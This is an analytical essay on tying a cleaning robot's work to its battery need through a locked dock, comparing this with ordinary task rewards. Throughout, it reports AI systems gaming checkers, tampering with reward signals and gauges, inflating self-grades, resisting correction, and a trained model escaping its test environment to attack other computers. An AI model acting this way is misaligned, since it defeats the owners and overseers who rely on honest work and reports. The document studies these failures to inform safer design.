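Asking the agent not to cheat has mixed results. In tests by METR in 2025, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts under the original instructions, 70 per cent when the instructions included "Please do not reward hack," and 95 per cent when they asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that instructions stressing valid methods cut cheating by 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but by only 5 to 9 for four other models. In 59 per cent of the runs counted as cheating, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its notes.

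Training can do more to prevent this kind of cheating. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard computer-security problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a figure of zero for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training, but had not trained the model on planted targets built for this test. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two such targets and does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

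Training on a faulty checker has the opposite effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and in simulations it also broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' computers to steal the answers. The model had never made such attacks before this training. It appeared to behave well when there was no obvious grader to satisfy.

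### What carries over to a dock

The cleaning robot could cheat for the same reason these agents do. A checker rewards a sign that the work was done, the agent can produce that sign more easily without doing the work, and it learns from the reward. The evolved creatures that fell over instead of walking show that this can happen with bodies and movement, and without a language model's knowledge about tests.

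The rates are much less likely to carry over to robots. A programming agent can often read the test, the answer or both in files next to its work, and copying them takes almost no effort. A robot has to find the gravel, pick it up and carry it. If each load of gravel used more than 6 points, the robot would do better with dirt. The language models also started with a great deal of human writing about tests and how to beat them, whereas a small robot that learns from its battery has to find the gravel by chance.

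On the other hand, a programming agent meets many different checkers, while the robot uses the same dock for years. The 24 cases in *K2-Horizon* came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, and a few tests were exploited repeatedly. The average of 4.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at a single dock. The rate will be close to zero if the dock has no weakness that the robot can find, but if it has one, the robot may use it for every load from then on.

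The pressure to cheat also depends on how much dirt there is. On a Sunday there is little, and finding a load might use 9 points instead of 6. The robot would then gain 1 point from collecting dirt and 9 from gravel, so a dock that worked well during a busy trial week may fail over a holiday. This resembles the language models that cheat when a task gets too hard.

Some of the remedies carry over too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* checks both an agent's answer and the record of how the agent reached it. To see what this check would miss, the researchers planted the correct answer in runs that had passed it. The check caught 36 of 38 planted answers that nothing in the record supported, but only 2 of 45 that code in the run had written out. A dock could compare each load with the robot's route and refuse to reward a full container if the robot had only been to the plant pot. The robot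 would then have a reason to drive around the office before collecting the gravel, which would use more charge. If the detour raised the charge used per load of gravel above 6 points, the robot would do better to collect the dirt.

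## Meeting the need without going through the work

A cleaning robot can lower its drive without its dock registering any load, even a false one such as gravel. It can find charge elsewhere, use less of it, alter its own gauge or set point, or get a person or device to supply charge for a reason other than a delivered load.

### Charge from somewhere else

Suppose someone leaves an unlocked socket near the cleaning robot. A trip to the socket uses 2 points of charge and brings 10, a net gain of 8, compared with 4 for a load of dirt. The robot loses 1 point an hour, so 12 or 13 trips will keep it running for 100 hours without cleaning. If people often use the socket and the robot can make only five trips, it gains 40 points there and needs 60 from dirt. It then collects 15 loads instead of the 25 it would need without the socket.

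A coupling motivates work only if the agent has no easier way to get the resource. If an easier way meets part of the need, the agent works for the rest. How easy a way is depends on the burden on the agent, such as charge used, delay and overheating, and not on the owner's electricity bill.

A leakier battery may reduce the work a robot does if there is a free charger nearby, although an earlier section suggested it as a way to get more work. Berto and colleagues gave simulated robots free charging stations and varied how fast the robots used energy. The robot that used energy most slowly explored a little but stayed close to the stations, and the one that used it fastest stayed inside them as long as it could.

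PolyWorld, a simulated world of evolving creatures with small neural networks for brains, shows how a designer can supply free energy by accident. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger explains that every action and the running of the brain use energy. A creature replaces this energy by eating food that grows in the world or by killing another creature, which turns into food. In early runs, Yaeger kept getting populations he called "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead.

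At the time, each newborn came with a good supply of energy, none of it from its parents. Yaeger writes in *Polyworld Movies*, a web page of recordings from the project, that "children became an excellent energy source". Suppose a newborn arrives with 50 units of energy, and mating and killing use 10. The parents can gain up to 40 units by eating it. If the 50 units come from the parents, they lose 10 instead. Yaeger changed the simulation so that parents supplied their offspring's energy, and the static cannibal populations never came back, though he still saw clusters and moving swarms.

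Free food only partly explained the cannibal populations, which still appeared when Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures left behind. He concluded that the main benefit of staying put was having mates nearby. These creatures had no set points, and evolution favoured whatever left more offspring. As a similar test, the owner of a robot that loiters near an unlocked socket could cut the socket's power and see whether the robot leaves.

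A robot can also get energy from other workers. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs described by Lehman and colleagues, some programs evolved to capture other programs' processors and use them to copy themselves. Similarly, a cleaning robot that could draw current from another robot's battery could live off that robot's work.

### Using less

The robot can also reduce its need. Suppose it learns to switch off its camera, radio and motors between loads, which cuts its idle loss from 1 point an hour to 0.1. Two or three loads are then enough for 100 hours, and the owner can't reach the robot by radio between loads.

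Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs. Its developers limited how much processor time a program could use, so the system produced programs that slept forever and used none.

Sleeping weakens the coupling less than a free socket does. It slows the loss of charge but can't refill the battery, so the robot still has to work eventually. But some needs do recover with rest. Hot motors, for example, cool down when they stop. The simulated agent built by Laurencon and colleagues has two kinds of fatigue, one from moving too long and one from going without sleep, and it can sleep anywhere at any time. Fatigue would give such an agent no reason to clean. Battery charge is a better need to tie work to because it falls even during rest.

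The designer could add an idle loss that the robot can't switch off. PolyWorld's creatures lose a fixed amount of energy at every step on top of what their actions and brains use. But Yaeger multiplied the total by the creature's strength, so creatures could still lose less energy by evolving to be weaker. For the same activity, a creature at the bottom of the typical range of strengths used a quarter as much energy as one at the top, though it was worse at fighting. A fixed loss also wastes electricity. Of the 250 points that the cleaning robot gets for 25 loads, 100 only replace its idle loss.

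### A gauge that always reads full

The robot's reward depends on its battery gauge and on a set point stored in its memory. If the robot can change either, it can lower its drive without charging. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which turns information into reward, from tampering with that information. Rewriting the set point changes the reward function, while jamming the gauge changes the information.

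They analyse both with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In a coupling, the intended path runs from cleaning through the dock, battery and gauge to the reward. If the robot can reach the gauge's wiring, a shorter path runs from its action straight to the gauge and then to the reward. The diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that the agent has one, because that depends on whether tampering brings more reward.

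With drive-reduction reward, an agent's total reward can't exceed its present drive, and tampering can reach that limit. A delivery robot at 40 per cent charge, with a set point of 80, has a drive of 16. If it jams its gauge at 80, its drive is computed as zero from then on, so it gets the full 16. Moving the set point to 40 also brings 16, though the robot would have to keep moving it as the battery drained. Deliveries bring less, because each one lowers the charge before raising it.

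In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary device they called the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They considered an idealised agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Once the agent is confident enough that it has a delusion box, it uses the box to set its reward to 1 permanently. If it would otherwise average a reward of r, it does this by the time it puts the probability of having a box above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds for an agent that averages half the maximum reward.

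Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a fixed goal would also use the box, as would one rewarded for predicting its observations. Only an agent built to learn as much as possible about its environment would not use it constantly, because the box would hide that environment.

### Why a flat battery may not be a deterrent

A robot that falsifies its own sensor readings still has the underlying need, just as a battery that falsely reads full still runs flat. Whether this deters the robot from falsifying them depends on how it chooses its actions.

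A robot that can predict its real charge and judges its plans by that prediction has a reason not to tamper with its battery gauge. Suppose the delivery robot is at 50 per cent charge, loses 1 point an hour, and could jam its gauge at 80. It predicts that if it did, its battery would be empty in 50 hours and its drive would rise from 9 to 64, so it leaves the gauge alone.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, in which an agent values outcomes in its model of the world instead of its latest observations. The approach requires an accurate model, though Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has worse problems than tampering, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But a robot with an excellent model of the office might still be wrong about its battery if the gauge was its only source of information about the charge.

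Foresight doesn't help if the robot judges its future by the jammed gauge. Its drive then reads zero, so it gets zero reward for each further step, the same as it gets once the battery is flat and it has stopped. It therefore has no reason to avoid stopping, even if it can predict exactly when that will happen.

Ring and Orseau's agent has a reason to keep running, because it gets a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. In a second version of their thought experiment, the environment could overwrite the agent's program with a simple one that got no reward. They argued that the best policy was to keep the box set to 1 and otherwise act exactly like an agent trying only to preserve its own program. The agent could still see real dangers, because it needed to falsify only the reward.

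A cleaning robot with a steady reward for a full reading might do the same, jamming its gauge and then cleaning just enough to keep the battery from going flat. In the long run, it would still collect 25 loads per 100 hours, because holding the charge at 10 per cent takes as much work as holding it at 80. But it would first sit idle for 70 hours while its charge fell from 80 to 10, and would then have little in reserve. Its work would still be coupled to its need in this case, because it would need real charge to keep receiving the reward.

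The designer could get a similar result by counting a shutdown as a very large drive. This would work only if a separate circuit, out of the robot's reach, detected the shutdown.

Selection can also remove agents that deceive themselves. If an owner copies only the robots that keep running, those that jam their gauges will disappear. But selection works only on deceptions that have already done harm. In a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Rats had evolved over a long time to meet their real needs, but none of their ancestors had ever had such a lever.

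The reply fails completely for a robot that learns only from its gauge. If the robot jams the gauge by chance, it gets a large reward, then zeros until it runs out of charge. It never receives a penalty, so if the owner recharges and restarts it, it has reason to jam the gauge again.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it also needs them to make decisions. That reason depends on bad decisions reducing the agent's reward. A robot that uses its gauge to decide when to dock seems to need accurate readings, but with the gauge jammed at 80, it loses no reward by running flat.

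They describe a remedy for the set point in which the agent judges every plan by its present reward function. A robot with a set point of 80 per cent would judge a future at 40 per cent to be bad, even if its set point will be 40 by then. Some agents of this type would also resist correction, because a new set point would make them act against the present one. In a small example, the designer mistakenly rewards the agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent avoids the user who would correct the mistake. Another version of the agent plans as though its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper with the function. It accepts the correction and then collects diamonds.

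### A button that resets the need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a learning agent can reset its own needs. The agent lived in a small grid world where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It got a task reward for reaching the goal and a drive-reduction reward for relieving three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, it also had an action that set all three needs to zero.

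The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

Agents could still earn more reward by doing the task. The needs began with a total drive of 0.75, so an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, however often it pressed the button. An agent that pressed once or twice and also reached the goal would earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The agents never learned to do this reliably. Their actions stayed close to random, but they pressed the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, which was enough to collect more than 90 per cent of the maximum reward from their needs.

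Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, and this frequent relief outweighs the rare reward for reaching the goal. The button brought relief at once, wherever the agent stood, while the goal took a long sequence of correct moves. Metoyer also cites a 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents settled into rewarding strategies before they had found safer ones. For a learning agent, then, the work must take little effort and also be easy to discover.

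A small charge for each press solved the problem:

| Cost of each press | Runs in which the agent learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would not be enough to stop the agents from using the button. In a simplified version of the world, a perfect planner stopped using it once the penalty exceeded about 0.011. The learning agents may need a larger penalty than that, but Metoyer tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1.

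These results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The agents also received a task reward, which a purely homeostatic robot lacks. If such a robot had a button that reset its drive without effort, pressing it would be the best policy, and the owner would have to make that take more effort than cleaning.

Language models can also influence their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models grade their own work and found that the grades became inflated when those grades determined the reward. They conclude that an agent must not control its reward signal or be able to gain control of it. This requirement is difficult to meet in a robot that carries its own battery, gauge and set point.

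### Getting charge from people

If a robot relies on a person to charge it, its actions affect its reward through that person's behaviour, so it has an incentive to influence whatever makes the person plug it in. This is what the owner wants if the person plugs it in because the floor is clean. But people may also plug it in because it is beeping, looks pitiful or is in their way.

Suppose the robot stands in a doorway whenever its charge is low. This uses 1 point, and half the time somebody plugs it in to get it to move, which adds 10 points. The average gain is 4 points, the same as for a load of dirt. If people plug it in three times out of four, the average gain is 6.5 points, and blocking the doorway gains more than cleaning. The robot can learn this without understanding people, because the charge reinforces standing in doorways just as it would reinforce cleaning. Each person who plugs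 the robot in makes it more likely to block a doorway again.

Devices can create the same problem. If a dock releases emergency charge whenever the robot reports a fault, the robot will learn to report faults. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives software updates by radio and learns to write its own. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

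If people are judging the work, the owner can't remove their influence on the charge. The owner could have them inspect the floor when the robot is out of sight and release the charge by a fixed rule. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the agent's reward depends on what the user would have decided if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The robot would then gain nothing by pestering anyone. But someone has to work out what the user would have decided, and a strict rule prevents people from rescuing a robot that has run short of charge through bad luck.

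### Closing the other routes

Everitt and colleagues consider isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable. Closing loopholes one by one can also be slow. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an evolutionary program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found an arrangement that broke another law of physics, and they then ended the collaboration.

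Metoyer's result suggests that an owner may not need to make the alternatives impossible, only more demanding than the work, but the owner has to know how demanding they are. Suppose the robot can use 5 points to reach a socket on another floor and get 10 there, a net gain of 5. Raising the reward for a load of dirt from 10 points to 12 raises the net gain per load from 4 to 6, so the robot goes back to cleaning. But it now needs only about 17 loads in 100 hours instead of 25. The owner could instead put the socket out of reach and keep all 25 loads.

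A meter can reveal energy sources that the owner hasn't thought of. Yaeger plotted the energy entering PolyWorld as food against the energy leaving it, which should balance if the world creates no free energy. The cleaning robot's owner could likewise compare the energy the robot uses with the energy the dock supplies. When the robot made five trips to the unlocked socket, it used 200 points in 100 hours, but the dock supplied only 150. The 50-point gap would show that the robot had another source, but not where it was. This check works only if the robot can't alter the meter, and it wouldn't reveal any charge that a sympathetic colleague released through the dock.

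To ensure that the robot gets charge only after it cleans, the owner therefore needs a much longer description of the office. It has to cover the sockets, the other robots' batteries, the power-saving modes, the wiring of the gauge and the habits of the people who work there. The owner also has to update it whenever the office changes, even if somebody only leaves a laptop charger on the floor.

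## Whether the coupling is task-reward design in another place

An owner who has to keep track of every socket, gauge and sympathetic colleague may wonder what the coupling has saved. To write a task reward for cleaning, a designer decides what counts as a load of dirt and how much it is worth. The owner of the locked dock has decided both of these things too. A sceptic could therefore say that a coupling is a task reward that has moved from the robot's program to the building. The argument runs like this:

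1. Only its internal state motivates a homeostatic agent.
2. To get a job done, the designer must therefore make the job change that state.
3. Something must then register the job and set the size of the change.
4. A rule that turns registered events into amounts of reward is a reward function.
5. So the designer has written a task reward after all.

The starting point is true by definition, but it is slightly too strong to say that the job itself must change the agent's state. Suppose the owner fixes a mop under the robot and alternates the power between two chargers at opposite ends of a corridor. The robot has to cross the corridor to recharge, and it mops as it goes. Nothing registers the mopping, and the robot would get as much charge with a dry mop. The simulated agents that Yoshida and colleagues describe learned to walk in the same way. The arrangement lasts only while the robot can't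 remove the mop, because dragging it uses charge. The owner also had to decide that crossing the corridor should bring charge, so this exception doesn't help the defender of couplings much.

The objection is weakest for natural couplings, which have no checker to register that the job was done. Gated couplings have one by definition, so we still have to ask whether the dock's rule amounts to a reward function. We can settle that by writing the function out.

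### Two robots with the same reward

The cleaning robot loses 1 point of charge an hour, uses 6 more to collect a load and gets 10 from the dock. Suppose each load takes an hour and the dock delivers the charge at once. The robot's drive is the square of its deficit divided by 100.

We could build a second robot that draws its power from a cable and never needs to charge. Its program keeps a number called the ledger, which starts at the first robot's battery level. The ledger goes down by 1 every hour and by another 6 when the robot collects a load, and goes up by 10 when the dock registers a load. The program computes a drive from the ledger and rewards the robot for reducing it. In an hour with a load, the deficit shrinks by 3, so the reward is D(x) − D(x − 3), where x is the deficit at the start of the hour. In an idle hour, the reward is D(x) − D(x + 1).

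| Deficit at the start | Reward for an hour with a load | Reward for an idle hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.11 | −0.41 |
| 5 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

This is an ordinary task reward, since a designer wrote it and attached it to registered loads. If the cabled robot can read its ledger as the other robot reads its battery gauge, both get the same reward for the same actions and will learn the same behaviour under the same learning algorithm. So the objection is right about gated couplings. The rule that credits the robot for loads and the drive together make a task reward that depends on how much the robot has recently earned and used.

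The two robots differ when something happens that the ledger doesn't record. If a thick carpet raises the charge used per load from 6 points to 8, the battery loses 8 and the robot that runs on it can learn to start with the bare floors, but the ledger still deducts 6. If someone leaves a socket unlocked, the robot with the battery can keep itself charged from it, while the cabled robot gains nothing there. If the deficit reaches the size of the battery, the robot with the battery stops, while the cabled robot keeps running with a bad score.

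The designer has therefore written only part of the coupled robot's reward. The rest comes from whatever else changes its battery level, so the reward reflects effort more accurately, but the robot can also more easily earn it without doing the task.

### Rewards that a coupling cannot reproduce

A designer with a ledger can reproduce any gated coupling, except for effects that nobody thought to list, but a coupling can reproduce only some task rewards.

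The simplest task reward gives the same amount for every load. To match it, the dock would have to adjust each payment to the robot's deficit, because the same charge is worth less to a fuller robot. With the squared drive, a payment is worth a reward of T when

payment = x − √(x² − 100T)

Suppose the owner wants the robot to get a reward of 3 each time the dock charges it. At a deficit of 40, that takes about 3.9 points of charge, and at a deficit of 20 it takes 10. Below a deficit of about 17, no amount of charge is enough, because the robot's whole drive is less than 3. The dock can therefore imitate a constant reward only when the deficit is above about 17, and it has to read the robot's battery to do so.

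Task priorities are also hard to reproduce. Suppose the dock gives 15 points of charge for an urgent spill and 5 for an ordinary load, and the robot's drive is its distance from its set point. At a deficit of 20, the spill is worth three times as much to the robot as the load. At a deficit of 8, the spill is worth only 1 and the load 5, because 15 points would leave the robot 7 above its set point. A robot that can unplug itself avoids this reversal, but at a deficit of 4 both jobs are worth 4 to it, so it has no reason to hurry to the spill.

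A coupling can't reproduce an open-ended reward, because the robot's total reward has a ceiling. The owner can use charge only to set the robot's rate of work. If one month brings twice as much dirt as usual, the owner has to give less charge per unit of dirt to get it all collected, whereas a fixed task reward would work for both months.

With a task reward, a designer can also subtract a small amount for each scuff on the skirting board. A dock can penalize the robot mildly only by withholding part of its next charge. This has no effect when the battery is full, and the robot may not connect it with a scuff it made hours earlier. Draining the battery would be a stronger penalty, but it could leave the robot stranded.

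Formal work on incentives often assumes the same restriction. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) lists "No punishments" among the conditions that an incentive must meet, and *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) requires every payment to be zero or more. The owner can sometimes avoid using penalties by changing the room. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), the user estimates how much harm the agent's current behaviour does and changes the environment if the harm exceeds a chosen tolerance. The agent then plans again, perhaps with a longer route to its goal. For the cleaning robot, the change could be a rubber strip along the skirting board.

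Finally, charging a robot as a reward for work takes time, costs money and can happen only at the dock, whereas a reward number in a program is free and can reach the robot anywhere. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses a model in which whatever one party adds to the agent's reward is subtracted from that party's own. If a robot is rewarded only for loads, doubling that reward leaves its best policy unchanged, but doubling the charge the dock gives it for work makes it work less.

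Direct task rewards also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the present state produces the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the owner wants the robot to go round every room in the same direction, and doesn't mind which. If a reward makes "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" equally good and better than anything else, both directions must be optimal in every room, so a robot that mixes them does just as well. The designer has to give the robot a memory of its earlier turns. A dock that registers only loads has the same problem.

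### Work that needs no meter

The best reply to the objection is that in a natural coupling, nobody has to build a checker to register the job or set how much the job changes the robot's internal state. A slug's chemistry would have determined how much energy SlugBot got from it, just as the wiring determined how much the Brussels robots got from their work. The sceptic's argument therefore fails at its third step.

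I think this reply is correct, but it covers very few jobs, such as catching slugs, consuming waste and switching off lights that drain a shared battery. There may be others in farming and waste disposal, where the unwanted material is often edible. But the particular job an owner wants done will usually yield nothing the robot needs.

Somebody also has to find jobs that meet the robot's needs. The Bristol group chose slugs partly because farmers wanted to be rid of them. A robot could have fed just as naturally on earthworms, but that would have damaged the soil. Either animal could feed the robot, so the farmers' interests entered the design when the engineers chose the prey. The designer of a natural coupling uses those interests to rule out other jobs, rather than writing them into a task reward.

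The designer may also have to set the size of the reward. Imagine a robot that cleans solar panels and runs on the electricity they produce. Wiping off dust brings more current, so nobody has to measure the robot's work separately. Suppose the clean panels produce 1,000 watts in sunshine and the robot needs an average of 10. If dust halves the output, the robot still has 50 times what it needs and no reason to clean. The owner could wire the robot to receive 1 per cent of the output, so that any dust leaves it short. The panels would still determine how much current each wipe adds, but the owner would have set the robot's share, which is a reward rule with one parameter.

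### Counting the choices for one cleaning robot

The table compares three cleaning robots. The first has a task reward for each load and a rule that sends it to a free charger when its battery is low. The second has only a drive and recharges at the locked dock. The third has the same drive and digests the food scraps it sweeps up, as Ieropoulos imagined. "Moved" means the designer still makes the choice, but outside the reward code.

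| Choice | Direct task reward | Gated charger | Natural coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What registers a load | In the code | Moved to the dock | Removed |
| What a load is worth | In the code | Moved to the payment | Moved to the digester |
| What damage to penalise, and how much | In the code | Moved to the dock | Removed, along with the option |
| When to stop work and recharge | In the code | Removed | Removed |
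| How to keep the robot from altering its score | In the code | Moved to the gauge | Moved to the gauge |
| The set point and the shape of the drive | – | Added | Added |
| How fast the robot loses charge at rest | – | Added | Added |
| How soon the charge arrives | – | Added | Added |
| Which other sources of charge to close off | – | Added | Added |
| Which waste the robot can live on | – | – | Added |
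| Choices in total | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Another engineer might split the list differently, and the totals give equal weight to easy and hard choices. Finding waste that a robot can run on may be harder than all the other choices together, as EcoBot-II's tiny output suggests. I would put more weight on the pattern than on the totals, because the gated charger removes one of the five choices but moves the other four and adds four more.

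A drive for charge is useful because the robot learns for itself when to recharge, so the designer doesn't have to decide. But a designer who wants only this benefit can combine that drive with a task reward for cleaning and leave the charger unlocked.

Suppose the owner later wants the robot to water the plants as well. With a direct task reward, the designer adds a sensor and decides what a watered plant is worth compared with a load of dirt. Software can now do part of this. *RDA* (2026) defines the problem of producing a reward function from a text or video instruction. Its definition still includes a score for how well the resulting behaviour matches the instruction.

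At the locked dock, the new job also interferes with the old one. If the plants need watering ten times in 100 hours and each watering brings a net gain of 5 points, watering supplies 50 of the 100 points the robot needs, so it collects only 12 or 13 loads of dirt instead of 25. To get all 25 again, the owner has to cut the payment per load from 10 points to 8, which reduces the net gain per load to 2. The owner has to revisit the earlier payments each time a job is added, because all the jobs meet the same need.

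Watering brings no energy to the robot that lives on scraps. The owner would have to find a version of the job that feeds the robot, give the robot a new need that watering meets, or put a gate on the water.

### Does it matter that the reward is internal?

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a reason to think that the place where a reward arises is unimportant, although defenders of homeostatic agents often point to it. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the reward coming from the environment, but an animal's reward signals always arise inside it, for example in its dopamine system. The paper concludes that "all rewards are internal", so distinguishing internal from external reward isn't useful. Reinforcement learning theory is also "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", and it treats drive reduction as one reward function among many.

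They instead distinguish the agent's reward from its fitness. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life. In nature it stands for reproductive success, and in an experiment the researcher defines it. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a given agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face.

To show how far the two can differ, they put a learning agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, and each meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn from each function for 75,000 steps.

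Many of these rewards did better than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of the better ones penalised thirst. The best subtracted 0.04 from a hungry agent's reward when it was also thirsty. With a much larger penalty, agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

This grid is close to a coupling, since it lets the agent eat only after it has drunk, as the dock lets the robot charge only after it has cleaned. The result is partly encouraging for couplings, because it shows that the best reward for a goal may include things that are not part of the goal. A drive for charge might then get floors cleaned better than a reward for clean floors. But the researchers had to specify that only food counted, and then search for the reward that led the agent to eat the most. An owner who keeps adjusting how much charge the dock gives for cleaning until the office is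 clean is running the same kind of search, over amounts of charge instead of reward values.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger gap. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when it reached one. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps, compared with about 60 when it moved at random. The best reward they found gave the most weight to doing things the bird had not done recently, and it raised the average to about 409. They concluded that rewards for exploring and rewards for eating differ only in how directly they serve fitness.

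The same division of labour appears in recent work on automatic reward design. *MLREF* (2026) defines the problem as finding the reward function whose resulting policy scores highest on a fitness function, which the designer must supply. Its claim that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned" is true only if the environment stays the same, because locking the dock changes what the robot learns without changing its reward formula.

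Yoshida and colleagues' claim that robots could do without an external reward system is right about meeting needs, which is what they were discussing. Cleaning an office still requires an outside standard, because what counts as a load is defined in the dock, outside the robot's body.

Yoshida and Man make a better case, arguing that the settings of a homeostatic agent are "not arbitrarily defined" because the agent's survival and working order depend on them. This is largely right about a battery. A robot with a set point of 5 per cent will soon run out of charge, whereas changing a task reward from 50 to 5 has no comparable effect. But the argument applies only to the drive, not to the rule that converts work into charge. The robot must get charge from somewhere to survive, but nothing about its body determines that a load of dirt is worth 10 points.

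Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, wants agents to change their behaviour according to their internal state "rather than relying exclusively on externally defined reward functions". The important word is "exclusively". The review's own formula for combining the two is

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

where the cost grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets how much it counts. The task reward is still there, and the designer has to choose λ as well. Candia-Rivera suggests that with this formula, success at the task may be unable to make up for serious internal damage. That depends on the numbers. With λ at 1, a task reward of 20 outweighs a cost of 16, so the robot would gain by harming itself. To prevent this, the designer has to make the cost near the danger zone larger than any task reward the robot could earn.

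### When the owner cannot rewrite the agent

If a coupling involves as many choices as a task reward and gives less control, a designer who can edit the agent's reward will usually do better to edit it. That isn't possible if the owner bought a sealed robot, or if the agent is a person or an animal. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) studies this situation. An interested party wants to influence an agent that has its own way of making decisions, but the party can make only limited changes to the agent's environment. The paper's examples include encouraging users to contribute more to a website and rewarding students with gold stars.

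To state such a problem, the interested party has to describe the environment, the agent's preferences and abilities, how the agent turns these into decisions, which changes are allowed and what each change does. The interested party also needs a goal function, which scores the outcome and can include the cost of the change. For the cleaning robot, the allowed changes might be giving it up to 20 points a load, and the goal might be the value of a clean office minus the cost of electricity. If the owner knows the agent's preferences, the task is to work backwards from the desired behaviour to an environment in which the agent would choose it.

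If the owner doesn't know them, Zhang and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to find out:

1. Choose a score to aim for, halfway between the lowest and highest that are still in question.
2. Pick a description of the agent that fits everything it has done so far, along with an allowed change that would reach this score if the description were right.
3. Make the change and watch the agent.
4. If the score reaches the target, aim higher. If it doesn't, that description is wrong, so try another. If none is left that could reach the target, aim lower.

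If the list of possible descriptions is finite, the search always ends close to the best achievable score. It takes at most 27 rounds when there are 20 possible descriptions, scores run from 0 to 100, and the owner accepts a result within 1 of the best.

Suppose the owner wants 25 loads in 100 hours but doesn't know whether the robot uses 5, 6 or 7 points to collect each one. The owner guesses 5 and gives the robot 9 points per load. The robot collects 33 loads. Of the three values, only 6 would give that result, so the owner raises the amount to 10 points per load. *Embodied Cognitive Science* makes the general point that one agent's control over another depends on how well it knows the other's internal state. A robot that keeps learning is therefore harder to control, because an earlier description of its internal state may no longer be accurate.

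The method assumes that the agent doesn't think ahead about how its behaviour will affect later changes. In the example, a robot that did think ahead could collect 50 loads during the trial and appear to use 7 points a load. The owner would then set the payment at 11, and the robot would need only 20 loads in 100 hours from then on. Zhang and colleagues mention a special case in which a patient agent would still end up doing what the interested party wants, so that the incentives continue.

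This work supports the sceptic on one point. The goal function specifies what the owner counts as a good result, as a task reward does. The owner can keep it out of the robot but still has to write it. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that reward design can be treated as a special case of environment design in which the reward is the part that changes. On this view, setting a task reward and locking a dock are both forms of environment design.

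Later work keeps the goal function but allows a wider range of changes. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes methods that add or remove an agent's possible actions, for example to make its goal easier for an observer to recognise. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* presents a method that works for any objective, as long as the interested party supplies a way to measure it. In *EnvHarness* (2026), a language model redesigns the training environment of another AI agent. The model can block actions, change their results, alter what the agent sees and choose where the agent starts, but it can't change the reward. It is also instructed not to make the task impossible, and the same caution applies to setting payments at a dock.

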